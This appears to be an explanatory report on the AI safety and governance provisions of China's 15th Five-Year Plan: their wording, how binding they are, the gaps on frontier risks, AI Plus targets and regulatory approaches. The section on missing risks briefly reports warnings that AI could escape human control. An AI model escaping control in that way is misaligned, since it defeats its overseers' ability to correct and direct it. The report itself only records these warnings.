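# AI governance and safety provisions in China's 15th Five-Year Plan

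## What is China's 15th Five-Year Plan, and how binding is it?

China's 15th Five-Year Plan is the government's main statement of economic and social policy for 2026 to 2030. Its full title is the Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development. The National People's Congress (NPC), the country's legislature, approved it on 12 March 2026. The plan covers nearly all areas of government, from railways and grain to pensions and the army. It treats artificial intelligence (AI) mostly as a technology to spread through the economy. A smaller part of the text deals with controlling AI, and calls for better AI laws and ethical guidelines, stronger registration and security assessment, and a system to monitor, warn of and respond to AI risks.

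Regulators cannot fine a company for breaching a five-year plan, but officials are accountable for carrying it out, far more strictly for some parts than for others. Ministries also draw on the plan when deciding which rules to write next.

China adopted five-year planning from the Soviet Union and has used it since 1953. The early plans focused on detailed production targets. *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026) traces how the plans became less prescriptive. In 2003 the old planning commission, modelled on the Soviet agency Gosplan, became the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), and in 2006 the official word for "plan" changed from *jihua* to *guihua*, which suggests strategic guidance more than instruction. The 13th plan had 25 headline numerical targets, while the 14th and 15th have 20 each.

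### Who wrote the plan

The Communist Party decides the plan's content first, and state bodies work from its decisions. Preparation began in January 2025 under a group led by Xi Jinping, the Party leader and president. According to Harris, whose account follows Xi's own, six research teams went to the provinces, researchers in Beijing carried out 35 projects, and staff condensed more than a million comments into about 1,500 suggestions. The Politburo, the Party's top body of some twenty members, and its seven-man Standing Committee then revised the draft over at least five meetings. In October 2025 the Central Committee, the Party's assembly of about two hundred senior members, adopted the result as its Recommendations for the plan.

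The State Council, China's cabinet, then drafted the plan itself, with the NDRC leading the work. Deputies were considering the draft on 5 March 2026, according to *Top legislature reviews draft law on national development planning* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. They approved it a week later, and Xinhua published the full text on 13 March.

The NPC's approval of the plan was never in doubt. In *What to look out for at this year's meeting of China's legislature*, a Brookings Institution collection by Czin and Pearson (2026), the China scholar Jamie Horsley notes that the NPC has never voted down an item on the agenda of its annual session, though deputies make modest changes to drafts. Most of the legislature's real work happens during the rest of the year, in its permanent committees and in the NPC Standing Committee, the smaller body that passes most national laws. Harris finds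 that the plan adds detail to the Recommendations without departing from their main topics. The Party had therefore settled the plan's broad outline, presumably including the parts on AI, by October 2025.

The official Chinese text, the National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), has 18 parts, 62 chapters and 22 numbered boxes. The first box is a table of targets, and most of the others list projects. The State Council's *Main Objectives and Major Tasks for the 15th Five-Year Plan Period*, the part of the government's annual report that introduced the draft, puts the number of major projects at 109. Some boxes give quantities, such as 500,000 base stations for an upgraded form of 5G or about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power in operation. AI is the first of eight frontier fields listed in Box 8. Its entry covers chips, software, model design and explainable algorithms,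 and ends with research on AI data governance and safety or security technology, but it gives no quantities.

### The planning law

Until 2026, no statute set out how China makes its five-year plans. According to *NPC 2026* (2026), by NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, the process rested on a 2018 joint opinion of the Party and the State Council, a decision on economic oversight that the NPC Standing Committee overhauled in 2021, and customs such as the Party's recommendations every five years. The NPC adopted the Law on National Development Planning on the day it approved the 15th plan, and the law took effect immediately.

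Article 7 of the *Law on National Development Plans* (adopted text in Wei 2026) makes the Party's recommendations the basis of each plan and assigns the drafting to the State Council and its planning department, the NDRC. Under Articles 15 and 16, the draft goes to the Party leadership before it goes to the NPC. Article 20 forbids changes to a published plan except through the procedure in Article 21, in which the State Council proposes an adjustment, the Party leadership agrees, and the NPC Standing Committee approves it. According to NPC Observer, no earlier Chinese statute had given Party documents and institutions such detailed roles.

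Several other articles affect how binding the plan is. Article 4 ranks it above every other government plan. Article 26 requires regions and departments to make policies that fit the plan's directions for industry and regional development, and Article 27 gives the plan's major tasks and projects priority for central government funding. Under Article 34, delivery of the plan is "an important reference" for judging whether regions and departments have done their duty. Under Article 35, state employees can be held legally liable if they abuse their powers, neglect their duties or practise favouritism in planning work.

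All these duties fall on the state. Under Article 4, the plan guides and regulates the conduct of "social actors", a phrase that replaced "business entities" in the final version, but no article penalizes a company for not following the plan. An AI developer would not break the law merely by ignoring everything the plan says about risk.

Even for officials, the law is less binding than some readings suggest. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) describes it as a strong pull of power back to Beijing and says that failure to execute a plan now carries legal penalties. But Article 35 covers only misconduct and neglect, and an official can miss a target without either. *Two Sessions* also concedes that the standards of accountability for unauthorised changes are too vague to be effective. Tong Weidong, a legislative official quoted by CGTN (2026), said more modestly that the law would secure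 the "continuity, stability, and authority" of plans. That seems about right, because the law makes a plan harder to alter but does less to make the plan's individual provisions enforceable.

### Binding and indicative targets

Box 1 of the plan lists 20 main indicators in five fields, each labelled either binding (*yueshuxing*) or expected or anticipated (*yuqixing*), which translators usually write as "indicative". For indicative targets, the government states what it hopes for and tries to create the conditions for it. The mix of binding and indicative targets varies by field.

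| Field | Indicators | Binding | What the indicators measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic development | 3 | 0 | GDP growth, labour productivity, urbanisation |
| Innovation | 3 | 0 | Research spending, patents, digital industries' share of GDP |
| Wellbeing | 7 | 1 | Years of schooling (binding); jobs, incomes, health and care |
| Green development | 5 | 5 | Carbon intensity, non-fossil energy, air, water, forests |
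| Security | 2 | 2 | Capacity to produce grain and energy |

None of the plan's indicators covers AI safety or mentions AI by name. The closest is core digital industries' share of GDP, which the government expects to rise from 10.5 per cent to 12.5 per cent by 2030. This target is indicative rather than binding, and it measures only the sector's size.

The air pollution target shows what binding status adds. Instruments measure the concentration of PM2.5, the finest and most harmful airborne particles, in cities of prefecture level and above. It was 28 micrograms per cubic metre in 2025 and must be under 27 in 2030. Chapter 62 of the plan, which EUCLERA published in English as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, requires governments to break binding indicators down and assign responsibility for them, so that particular officials have a figure to meet. Their careers can depend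 on meeting it. According to the economist Zhou Li'an, whose work China Policy summarises, environmental and safety failures now act as absolute vetoes in the competition for promotion.

The plan's sentence on monitoring, warning of and responding to AI risks has no unit, baseline or 2030 target. A ministry could open a reporting hotline or build a national network of test centres and describe either as carrying out the plan, and an inspector would have no measure for judging the hotline inadequate.

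"Binding" describes who must answer for a target, and a binding target can still be easy to meet. A fall from 28 to just under 27 over five years is small, and Harris says many of the 20 targets are loose or easy to reach. Tasks without a numerical target can still be pursued, since most of the plan, including most of its content on spreading AI, is also outside Box 1.

Chapter 62 sorts tasks as well as indicators. Governments must assign responsibility for tasks in public services, environmental protection and "security safeguards", but for tasks in industrial development and structural adjustment they need only create favourable policies, institutions and laws. It is unclear which group AI risk belongs to. The security heading in Box 1 covers only grain and energy, which suggests that AI risk is not a "security safeguards" task, but an agency that wanted firm duties could fairly argue that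 it is.

### How ministries, provinces and budgets take up the plan

Documents issued after the plan assign responsibility for its provisions, set deadlines and allocate money. Under Article 22 of the planning law, the NDRC and other departments draft opinions on implementation, and every region and department then sets out its own arrangements. Ministries also write national thematic plans, each for one field. The NDRC checks that each thematic plan agrees with the five-year plan before it goes to the Party leadership and the State Council for approval. Provinces send the NDRC their own draft five-year plans for the same check before their people's congresses approve them.

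Annual plans turn five-year figures into yearly ones, but the AI risk system can't be divided this way. For carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP, the binding target is a cut of 17 per cent over five years, and the State Council set a cut of around 3.8 per cent for 2026, slightly faster than an even pace would require.

Funding is less certain. Chapter 62 commits medium-term fiscal plans and annual budgets to supporting the plan, and the planning law gives the plan's major tasks priority for central funds, subject to the ordinary budget laws. China Policy considers the mechanisms linking plans to budgets still underdeveloped. In any case, a task that the plan mentions in half a sentence, without a named project, has a weak claim to funding.

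Two agencies handle much of the AI work at this level. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and is the main enforcer of rules on AI services. It is also the office of a Party commission, which gives it more influence than an ordinary regulator. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry and many technical standards, so it helps both to promote AI and to set limits on it.

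### Laws, regulations, rules and standards

To bind companies, these agencies need legal instruments. The constitution ranks highest, followed by laws passed by the NPC or its Standing Committee, administrative regulations issued by the State Council, and departmental rules issued by ministries and agencies. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains who may issue departmental rules: cabinet-level departments, other State Council agencies with regulatory authority and, since the 2023 reform, other bodies named in a national law. There are far more instruments at the lower ranks. In environmental protection, for example, NPC Observer counts over 30 laws, more than 100 State Council regulations, and many more ministerial rules and policy documents.

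Rank matters because a ministry may create new duties for companies or citizens only on the basis of a law or a State Council regulation or decision. Most of China's AI-specific rules are departmental rules, so they rely on broader, higher-ranking statutes. Technical standards rank last. Some national standards are mandatory and others are only recommended, though a recommended standard can become hard to avoid once a regulator tests products against it.

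The five-year plan has no place in this hierarchy. The NPC approves it by resolution, and it influences the people who draft the legal instruments. If the plan calls for better AI laws, the CAC, the MIIT and the legislature's drafters know that the leadership wants such work done, which helps any official who already has a draft. The call does not oblige the NPC to pass anything by a given date, and the Party still has to agree to each step. Under a 2024 Party decision, reproduced in NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), Party committees lead lawmaking, people's congresses play the principal role and government departments give support.

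### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", and translators choose between them by context. In EUCLERA's translation, Chapter 51 is about the national *security* system and Chapter 53 is about public *safety*, but both Chinese titles use *anquan*. Within Chapter 4, the translation uses "safety" for the norms that factories must meet and "security" for supply chains.

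Choosing between "safety" and "security" as a translation of *anquan* is easy when the subject is factories or supply chains, but often hard when it is AI. The entry in Box 8 on AI *anquan* technology could refer to methods that keep a model from causing accidental harm (safety) or to the protection of models and data against attack (security). The word also covers threats to the state, so an official can apply it to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, the theft of a model by a foreign rival, and political content that the Party wants off the internet. The drafters had no need to separate these meanings, so "AI safety" in an English translation of the plan may include all of them.

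## What does the plan say about AI safety and governance?

Nearly all of the plan's commitments on AI safety are in Chapter 14, Section 2, which has five sentences and about 225 Chinese characters. Only two of them mention AI by name. The chapter comes at the end of the part on "Digital China", after one chapter on computing power, algorithms and data and another on putting AI to use. Its opening line pairs promotion with regulation and aims for a "beneficial, safe and fair" environment for development. The plan covers national security and public safety in a separate part, so the drafters treated AI governance mainly as a matter of running a digital economy well.

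### The five sentences and their verbs

The plan's verbs show what the drafters thought already existed and how far they wanted ministries to go. *Wanshan* and *jianquan* both mean roughly "improve" or "make complete", and imply that at least part of the thing is in place. *Jianli* means "establish". *Tuidong jianli*, "promote the establishment of", is a weaker promise to work towards something new, and *tansuo jianli*, "explore establishing", is only a promise to look into it. The table follows the order of the National People's Congress text.

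| Subject of the clause | Verb | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or security supervision of new technologies and business forms | *jianquan* | improve |
| Setting and adjusting technical standards; tiered management of technology applications | *goujian* | build |
| AI laws and regulations, policies, application norms, ethical guidelines | *wanshan* | improve |
| Algorithm registration, transparency management, security assessment and similar systems | *jianquan* | improve |
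| Rules on rights in AI output, and on the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users | *tansuo jianli* | explore establishing |
| Lifecycle risk management for AI | *tuidong jianli* | promote the establishment of |
| Risk prevention and control, covering monitoring, early warning and emergency response | *jianquan* | improve |
| Supervision of platform companies' data, algorithms, traffic and rules | *jiaqiang* | strengthen |
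| Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches and similar acts | *yifa daji* | crack down on, according to law |

EUCLERA's English translation has the state "advance a full-lifecycle AI risk management system", which suggests the system already exists, while the Chinese describes one that still has to be set up. The translation also omits the word *deng* (等), "and the like", which follows the lists of regulatory systems and offences and leaves both open. Regulators could add incident reporting to the first list, or AI-assisted fraud to the second, without going beyond the text's wording.

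The opening sentence covers all new technologies, including AI. Its most important phrase is probably "tiered management of technology applications", which means sorting the uses of a technology into levels and regulating some more heavily than others. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model might have to pass tests that a photo filter would not. But the plan doesn't define the levels or give a criterion for assigning uses to them, so regulators could sort by number of users or political sensitivity rather than by potential for physical harm.

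The next clause covers everything from national statutes to ethical guidelines. "Application norms" are rules for using AI in a particular setting, such as a school or a court. Because the verb is "improve", a ministry can satisfy the clause by amending what it already has. Chapter 5 contains a more direct promise to advance legislation on biomedicine, intelligent driving and the low-altitude economy (drones and small aircraft), but this clause does not explicitly promise a general AI law.

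The plan next lists registration, transparency management and security assessment. Registration, at least, was well established by 2026. *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*, a South China Morning Post report on the draft plan carried by The Star, dates the filing requirement for AI services to 2022. The verb *jianquan* commits ministries to keeping and developing these systems, but it doesn't specify how they should change. Stricter tests and quicker filing for harmless services would both count as improvements. "Transparency management" is even vaguer. It could cover labels on AI-generated images, information about how a model works, or both.

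The plan's weakest commitment is on ownership and responsibility. The state will explore rules on who holds rights in what an AI system produces, and on what developers, operators and users may do and are responsible for. The Star reported "strengthened rules" on ownership of AI-generated content, which overstates a clause that begins with "explore". EUCLERA's "rights and liabilities" is narrower than the Chinese *quanze*, which can include duties such as keeping records as well as paying for damage.

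The plan is firmer about what data developers may use to train their models than about who is responsible for the models' outputs. Chapter 12 commits the state to "establish" a system for the reasonable use of AI training data. The Chinese phrase for "reasonable use", *heli shiyong*, is also the ordinary legal term for fair use in copyright.

The third sentence contains the two provisions that matter most for safety. The first is lifecycle risk management, which means controlling an AI system's risks from design and training through to withdrawal. Its verb implies that China doesn't yet have a general system for this. The second provision, on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, uses *jianquan*, which suggests that parts of such a system already exist. It is unclear from the text how the two would fit together. The first seems to be about how carefully companies manage each product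 and the second about the state's ability to detect problems and respond, but a ministry could reasonably design them as a single scheme.

Chapter 5 hints at the regulatory style behind this by proposing to explore "sandbox" regulation, in which companies test products inside a limited zone under supervision, and "trigger-based" regulation. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang explains that under trigger-based regulation, officials let innovation go ahead without comprehensive rules and step in quickly when concrete risks appear. Zhang thinks China already treats generative AI this way, and concedes that sudden interventions can frighten investors. If officials apply trigger-based regulation to AI more widely, they will need a warning system that catches dangers early. The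 approach also works much better for harms that build up gradually than for a single catastrophic failure.

The fourth sentence contains a promise of closer supervision of the algorithms used by platform companies, such as shopping and delivery services. The stated purpose is for platforms, merchants and workers all to benefit, which has more to do with fair dealing than with dangerous AI.

The last sentence has the most forceful verb and needs the least institution-building. Police and regulators are to crack down on data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches "according to law", using powers they already hold. These are the only AI-related harms the section specifies. All three involve people misusing information rather than AI systems behaving in ways their developers did not intend.

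### Where the wording came from

Five months before the plan, the Recommendations of the Communist Party of China (CPC) Central Committee (2025) called for stronger AI governance and for better laws and regulations, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines. The plan repeats those four items in the same order. The State Council's drafters added the regulatory measures on registration, transparency and security assessment, output and responsibility, lifecycle risk management, and monitoring and response.

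The plan's sentence on lifecycle risk traces back to Xi Jinping, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis in AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi spoke of monitoring, early warning and emergency response in very similar terms. That origin probably helps the provision more than its verb does, since ministries are less likely to neglect the leader's own words.

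The previous five-year plan, for 2021 to 2025, had much less on the subject. The official text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和 2035 年远景目标纲要*, contains one line on speeding up innovation in AI *anquan* technology. The line is in a section on cybersecurity, next to research on cybersecurity technology and the competitiveness of the cybersecurity industry, so it most likely refers to protection against attack and not the broader question of whether an AI system behaves as it should. The same chapter also proposed exploring regulatory frameworks for driverless vehicles, online medicine, financial technology and smart delivery, and improving the related laws and ethics review rules. Much of that is AI governance, though the plan did not use the term.

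The 14th Five-Year Plan treated AI safety as a technology to develop, and the 15th adds a list of things for regulators to do about AI in general. AI Safety in China says in a heading that AI safety has entered a five-year plan "for the first time". That is wrong as it stands, and the article later acknowledges that the content is "not entirely new", citing the 2021 plan's line on safety technology. The two plans differ partly because of timing. In March 2021, China had no algorithm register to improve, and ChatGPT's release was more than a year and a half away.

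### Safety in other chapters

Chapter 13, on applying AI, contains the plan's most explicit call for caution. It says that the government should deploy large models in its own work in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner". This condition applies only to government use. For assisted diagnosis, precision medicine and care of the elderly, the chapter uses only the milder "orderly", which EUCLERA translates as "gradually". It includes no comparable qualifier for factories, shops and schools, although Chapter 14 presumably applies to them.

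Immediately after the sentence on government models, the plan calls for wider use of AI in "security governance", to improve early warning, command, management and immediate response. Box 10, which sets out the AI Plus programme, extends this to workplace safety inspections, disaster relief, policing and the management of cyberspace. It also proposes exploring a safety governance system in which people, "digital persons" and intelligent robots work together. A search of the plan for "AI" near "safety" or "security" will find many of these lines, which are about using AI for public order. Only the general provisions of Chapter 14 address whether the AI itself is reliable enough to direct an emergency response.

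Two passages on research could matter more than their position suggests. Box 8 lists AI safety and data governance technology, and Chapter 12 commits the state to establish and improve a system for evaluating what models can do. The plan uses "establish" here without the softening "promote" that it attaches to lifecycle risk management. The evaluation system appears in a section on better algorithms, so its first purpose is presumably to measure progress and compare products. But testing whether a model can help someone write malicious code takes much the same skills, and a ministry that wanted such tests could use this provision as a basis for them.

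The remaining references are brief. Chapter 11 calls in general terms for stronger law, ethics, integrity and security in science and technology. Other chapters deal with AI's effect on employment and with international AI rules.

### Risks missing from the plan

The plan mentions no frontier risks, which are the severe dangers that the most capable AI systems could pose, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, or a loss of human control. The omission is most noticeable in Chapter 12, which calls for exploring paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng* but attaches no safety condition. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or just "general-purpose AI". AI Safety in China describes this passage as the most novel one on AI in the plan.

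The plan has similar gaps elsewhere. It promotes open-source AI, which the economist Martin Chorzempa observes in the DigiChina collection that China and the United States both favour despite the safety risks. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and Chapter 14 has no provision for that. Box 10 encourages "companionship-oriented" applications but does not mention emotional dependence, although The Star reports that Chinese regulators have already addressed AI companions. The military part calls for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces but does not mention keeping them under human control.

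People at the same annual meetings in March 2026 spoke more openly about AI's risks than the plan does, so its drafters were almost certainly aware of them. AI Safety in China reports that Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and a member of the national political advisory body, warned that AI could escape human control and make cyberattacks far easier. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, spoke of "hacker agents". Both sell protection against such threats, so they had a commercial reason to raise them. The MIIT minister, who had no such interest, told reporters that AI must remain under people's control.

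AI Safety in China defends the plan's generality as sensible for a document that has to last five years. A list of AI dangers drawn up in early 2026 could indeed soon look dated, but the drafters were specific about other hazards. Chapter 48 lists endocrine disruptors, antibiotics and microplastics among the new pollutants to control, and calls for closer safety supervision of first-of-a-kind nuclear reactors. Chapter 14 itself mentions deepfakes. Another explanation, from Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology who co-edited the DigiChina collection, is that the Chinese government has steered discussion towards present uses of AI and away from possible future AGI. Officials who give little thought to AGI as a goal will probably not think much about its dangers either.

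Chapter 14 doesn't specify the kind of "risk", so an agency can cite the plan to justify testing whether models can help with bioweapons, or to justify addressing only deepfakes and leaked data.

Chapters 51 to 54, on national security and public safety, also do not mention AI by name, either in the English translation or in the Chinese original, where the term would be *rengong zhineng* (人工智能). Chapter 53 does single out biotechnology, requiring strict supervision of its research and use. The closest reference to AI is in the cybersecurity section of Chapter 52, which has a line on protecting "new technologies and new applications". According to Mei Danowski, a cybersecurity analyst writing for DigiChina, that section also contains the first call in a five-year plan for disaster recovery and backup systems. These would be useful after an AI-enabled attack, though the plan does not link them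 to AI.

The leadership still appears to see AI as a national security matter. Chapter 51 calls for stronger national security capabilities in "emerging fields" without listing them, but the matching sentence in the CPC Central Committee's Recommendations does list them: networks, data, AI, biology, ecology, nuclear matters, space, the deep sea, the polar regions and low-altitude airspace. The State Council's drafters seem to have shortened the sentence. Since the planning law makes the Recommendations the basis of the plan, officials will very likely use the Party's list to interpret "emerging fields".

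Even so, the Party's list doesn't fill the gap on frontier risks. Chapter 51 puts political security first, meaning the security of the regime, the political system and its ideology. A national security agency could take "AI" on the list to mean AI-generated hostile propaganda or dependence on foreign chips, and do nothing about models that escape their developers' control.

### Why counts of AI mentions differ

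Much commentary on the plan leads with how many times it mentions AI, but the counts differ. AI Safety in China counts 30 mentions in the new plan. The Star counts 52 in the draft, up almost fivefold from 11 in the 14th plan. Chorzempa also counts 52 in the new plan but only 6 in the old one, an almost ninefold increase.

The final Chinese text contains *rengong zhineng* 53 times. The figure of 52 is about right, and the difference of one could come from a late edit or a counting error. The figure of 30 is probably a count of passages, not words. Outside headings, the term appears in 33 sentences, often two or three times in one.

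The count also depends on the language searched. The Chinese terms for AI agents and embodied AI use a shorter word, *zhineng* ("intelligent"), so a search for the full Chinese term for AI misses them. EUCLERA's translation turns "intelligent agents" into "AI agents", which adds to an English count. A similar difference may explain why one source counts 6 mentions in the 14th plan and another counts 11, though neither describes its method.

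Any of these counts would support the claim that AI has become far more prominent since 2021, but they don't measure how much the state intends to do about safety. Box 10 alone accounts for 17 of the 53 occurrences, including seven in its title and headings, which repeat the name of the AI Plus programme. Chapter 14, Section 2 has three. A count also gives the "AI experience centres" that Box 10 promises consumers the same weight as the whole system of lifecycle risk management.

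### The 2026 Government Work Report

The annual Government Work Report, which Premier Li Qiang delivered to the legislature on 5 March 2026, also called for "improving AI governance". According to AI Safety in China, no earlier work report had contained such language. The 2024 report had a short passage on AI innovation and the AI Plus programme, and the 2025 report added specific technologies such as large models and AI-enabled phones. The 2026 report kept most of that, called for faster adoption of AI agents and promised support for open-source communities.

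The work report's phrase on governance is only a few words long and less detailed than Chapter 14. It matters because the report sets priorities for the current year, while a ministry can put off a task in a five-year plan until 2029. AI Safety in China cautiously reads the new language as a possible sign of further AI regulation in 2026.

The NDRC's annual report to the same session went further. For 2026, it called for "accelerating the construction of an AI safety risk prevention and control framework", but gave no completion date. The plan's sentence on AI risk does not include the word "accelerate". A year earlier, the NDRC had mentioned only integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications.

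## How do the safety provisions fit with the goal of spreading AI through the economy?

AI Plus, also written "AI+", is the Chinese government's programme for using AI throughout the economy and the state. It began with the 2024 Government Work Report, according to The Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance*. In August 2025, the State Council (2025) sent detailed guidance on it to every province and ministry. The 15th Five-Year Plan devotes most of Chapter 13 and all of Box 10 to AI Plus, compared with five sentences on regulation in Chapter 14.

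The guidance and Box 10 divide the programme into the same six fields. In science, the state will promote large models built for research. In industry, it expects AI to help balance power grids, forecast solar and wind output and breed crops. The consumption field covers AI phones, computers and robots. The wellbeing field covers AI teaching assistants, diagnosis in local clinics, and robots for jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. The last two fields are cooperation with other countries and governance, which includes policing. Chapter 12 covers what these plans require, such as computing power that small firms can afford and training data for energy, healthcare, finance and other sectors.

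Some of this was under way before the NPC approved the plan. Eight agencies, including the CAC, had already issued a follow-up for factories, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The CAC, the main enforcer of AI service rules, is therefore also formally responsible for spreading AI through manufacturing.

Safety comes last of the 14 numbered tasks in the State Council's guidance, but the entry describes the risks more specifically than the plan does. It lists hallucinations (confident false statements by a model), algorithmic bias and the "black box" problem of models whose workings nobody can inspect. It also called for monitoring, warning and emergency response systems seven months before the plan did. Another task is to improve arrangements for trial and error and for tolerating failure in AI applications, presumably so that officials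 and managers don't avoid AI for fear of blame. The guidance doesn't explain which failures officials should tolerate and which should trigger an emergency response.

### What the targets measure

The best-known AI Plus targets are a penetration rate (*pujilü*) of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 for what the State Council's original Chinese text calls "applications such as new-generation smart terminals and agents". Terminals are devices such as phones, cars and watches, and agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which the government carries on its English website, describes the target correctly. Other press reports often misstate the figures as shares of the economy, probably because the State Council's sentence on the target begins by calling for "broad and deep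 integration" of AI with the six fields by 2027, a goal for which it gives no number.

The percentages are hard to interpret even when quoted correctly, because the guidance doesn't define what they are percentages of. They could refer to people, households, firms or devices sold. Putting an AI assistant on nine in ten new phones is much easier than getting nine in ten firms to rely on agents.

In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, an analysis for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati calls the figures aspirational and treats them as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts. The plan supports that reading, since neither Chapter 13 nor Box 10 repeats the percentages and they are not among the plan's 20 main indicators.

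Local governments have adopted the targets anyway. Chongqing, a huge municipality in the south-west, went further than the central government in its AI Plus action plan of December 2025, which set goals of over 70 per cent by 2026 and over 80 per cent by 2027. The municipal government's longer-term programme, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), includes the national figure of 90 per cent for 2030 but leaves the 2025 baseline blank, so officials could hardly show how much progress they had made.

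The same Chongqing document has 13 indicators, of which only the two on safety are binding. Illegal information may make up no more than 5 per cent of training data, and at least 90 per cent of model output must pass inspection. The safety targets therefore formally outrank the adoption target. But they measure whether content is acceptable, which in China includes being politically acceptable, and they would not detect a model that gives bad but legal medical advice. A note under the table also describes all 13 indicators as guidance and policy reference only, so it is unclear what "binding" adds.

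Two other numbers often appear beside the adoption targets.

| Goal | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Penetration of smart devices, agents and similar applications | State Council guidance |
| 12.5% of GDP by 2030 | Value added by core digital industries | Indicative target in the plan |
| Over 10 trillion yuan by 2030 | Size of AI-related industries | Forecast by the head of the NDRC |

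The 12.5 per cent target covers much more than AI, including telecommunications, cloud computing and chips. Its 10.5 per cent baseline is from 2024. The target counts only industries that make digital technology, so a steelworks that uses AI to cut waste does not add to it. The Strategist reports that the 10 trillion yuan figure is a forecast Zheng Shanjie, head of the NDRC, gave in March 2026. With GDP just above 140 trillion yuan, core digital industries already produce about 15 trillion. AI-related industries worth 10 trillion would be very large by comparison, so the forecast is probably based on a loose definition or on total sales instead of value added.

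All these figures measure quantity. Arcesati suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a better test of success than the number of robots deployed. A province could also meet every national goal in the table without having any AI system tested for safety.

### General AI or AGI?

The meaning of Chapter 12's clause on exploring paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng* depends heavily on whether the term is translated as "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". AGI usually means a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and it would bring many of the frontier risks that the plan omits. General-purpose AI, loosely meaning a model with many uses, already exists in today's chatbots.

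Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina collection, prefers the translation "general-purpose". She argues that the Chinese term describes a tool's range of uses, while American definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) stress human-like intelligence. *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, a note from the Chinese policy consultancy Trivium China, instead calls the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society also translates the term as AGI.

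"AGI" fits the context better. The plan's next sentence promotes general-purpose large models and industry-specific models as technologies that already exist, so the state would not need to explore paths towards them. Chongqing's programme uses the same term for systems that generalise across fields, learn and evolve by themselves, and make decisions driven by values, which is well beyond a tool with many uses. One city's usage can't settle what the national drafters meant, but it shows how officials who must carry out the plan understand the term.

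Whichever translation is right, the commitment is weak. Trivium reads "exploring" as a hedge, suggesting that Beijing may doubt that building ever-larger models is the only route, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. Costigan points out that the idea appears in the five-year plan but not in the annual work report, so officials apparently see it as a longer-term matter. Chongqing calls for general systems that are trustworthy and explainable, and for exploring limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents, conditions that the national clause lacks.

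### Sandboxes and triggers

Chapter 2 of the plan offers a general principle for any conflict between speed and control, "ensuring both development and security", but it is too broad to decide a particular case. The two methods in Chapter 5 are more useful, and they differ in when the state acts. Under trigger-based regulation, officials wait for a concrete risk before they intervene. A sandbox requires them to act first, by permitting what the law would otherwise prevent.

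Angela Huyue Zhang points to these two methods to argue that law in China is "critical infrastructure for innovation", contrary to the common view that China relies on subsidies and that law hardly matters. Zhang's main example is driverless cars, which companies can't put on public roads until the rules change. Chinese regulators therefore set up test zones, authorised pilots, and gradually wrote rules on liability, insurance and technical standards. By March 2026 robotaxis had reached more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States, where companies had begun experimenting years earlier. Zhang attributes the difference to a hierarchical political system that can align legislation, permits and local trials once it decides that a sector is strategic.

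Besides noting the risk of frightening investors, Zhang concedes that democracies' slower procedures can better protect individual liberty and public safety. In an earlier paper, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) argued more bluntly that recent Chinese AI rules gave the public "little protective value" and that their important function was to inform and coordinate the industry. If that is right, more rules of the same kind under Chapter 14 would not necessarily make the public safer.

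Another legal scholar, Zhang Linghan, describes much the same pattern with more approval in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). In Zhang's account, Chinese regulators have stepped in when particular applications began to cause tangible social concern, which has let them keep pace with the technology better than a single overarching law would. The disagreement is largely about how much harm people suffer before regulators act and how much the action then helps them.

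### Driverless cars in Wuhan

National law is still mostly written for cars with drivers (Zhang, Zhu and Xu of the law firm Fangda Partners, *China's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*), so cities have written their own rules. Beijing requires carmakers to ensure that self-driving systems are reliable and to control software updates strictly (CleanTechnica, 2025). Robotaxi operators there must monitor their vehicles continuously and report data to the city. Shenzhen sorts its roads into tiers for testing (Gasgoo, *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License*, 2026), a working example of the "tiered management" in Chapter 14.

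On the evening of 31 March 2026, 19 days after the NPC approved the plan, robotaxis operated by the technology company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Baidu's 3,000-square-kilometre operating area there was its largest driverless zone in China. Ifeng's hundred-day retrospective, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives the number of stopped cars as 80 to 100, while the AI Incident Database's *Entity: Baidu* page gives at least 100. Several cars hit the stopped robotaxis from behind, and some passengers waited nearly two hours on an elevated road because the emergency button and in-car phone brought no effective help. Police reported no injuries.

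According to Ifeng, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and had each made a "minimal risk" manoeuvre by stopping where they were. If so, each car worked as designed, but together they blocked the city's main roads, a problem that testing one vehicle at a time could easily have missed.

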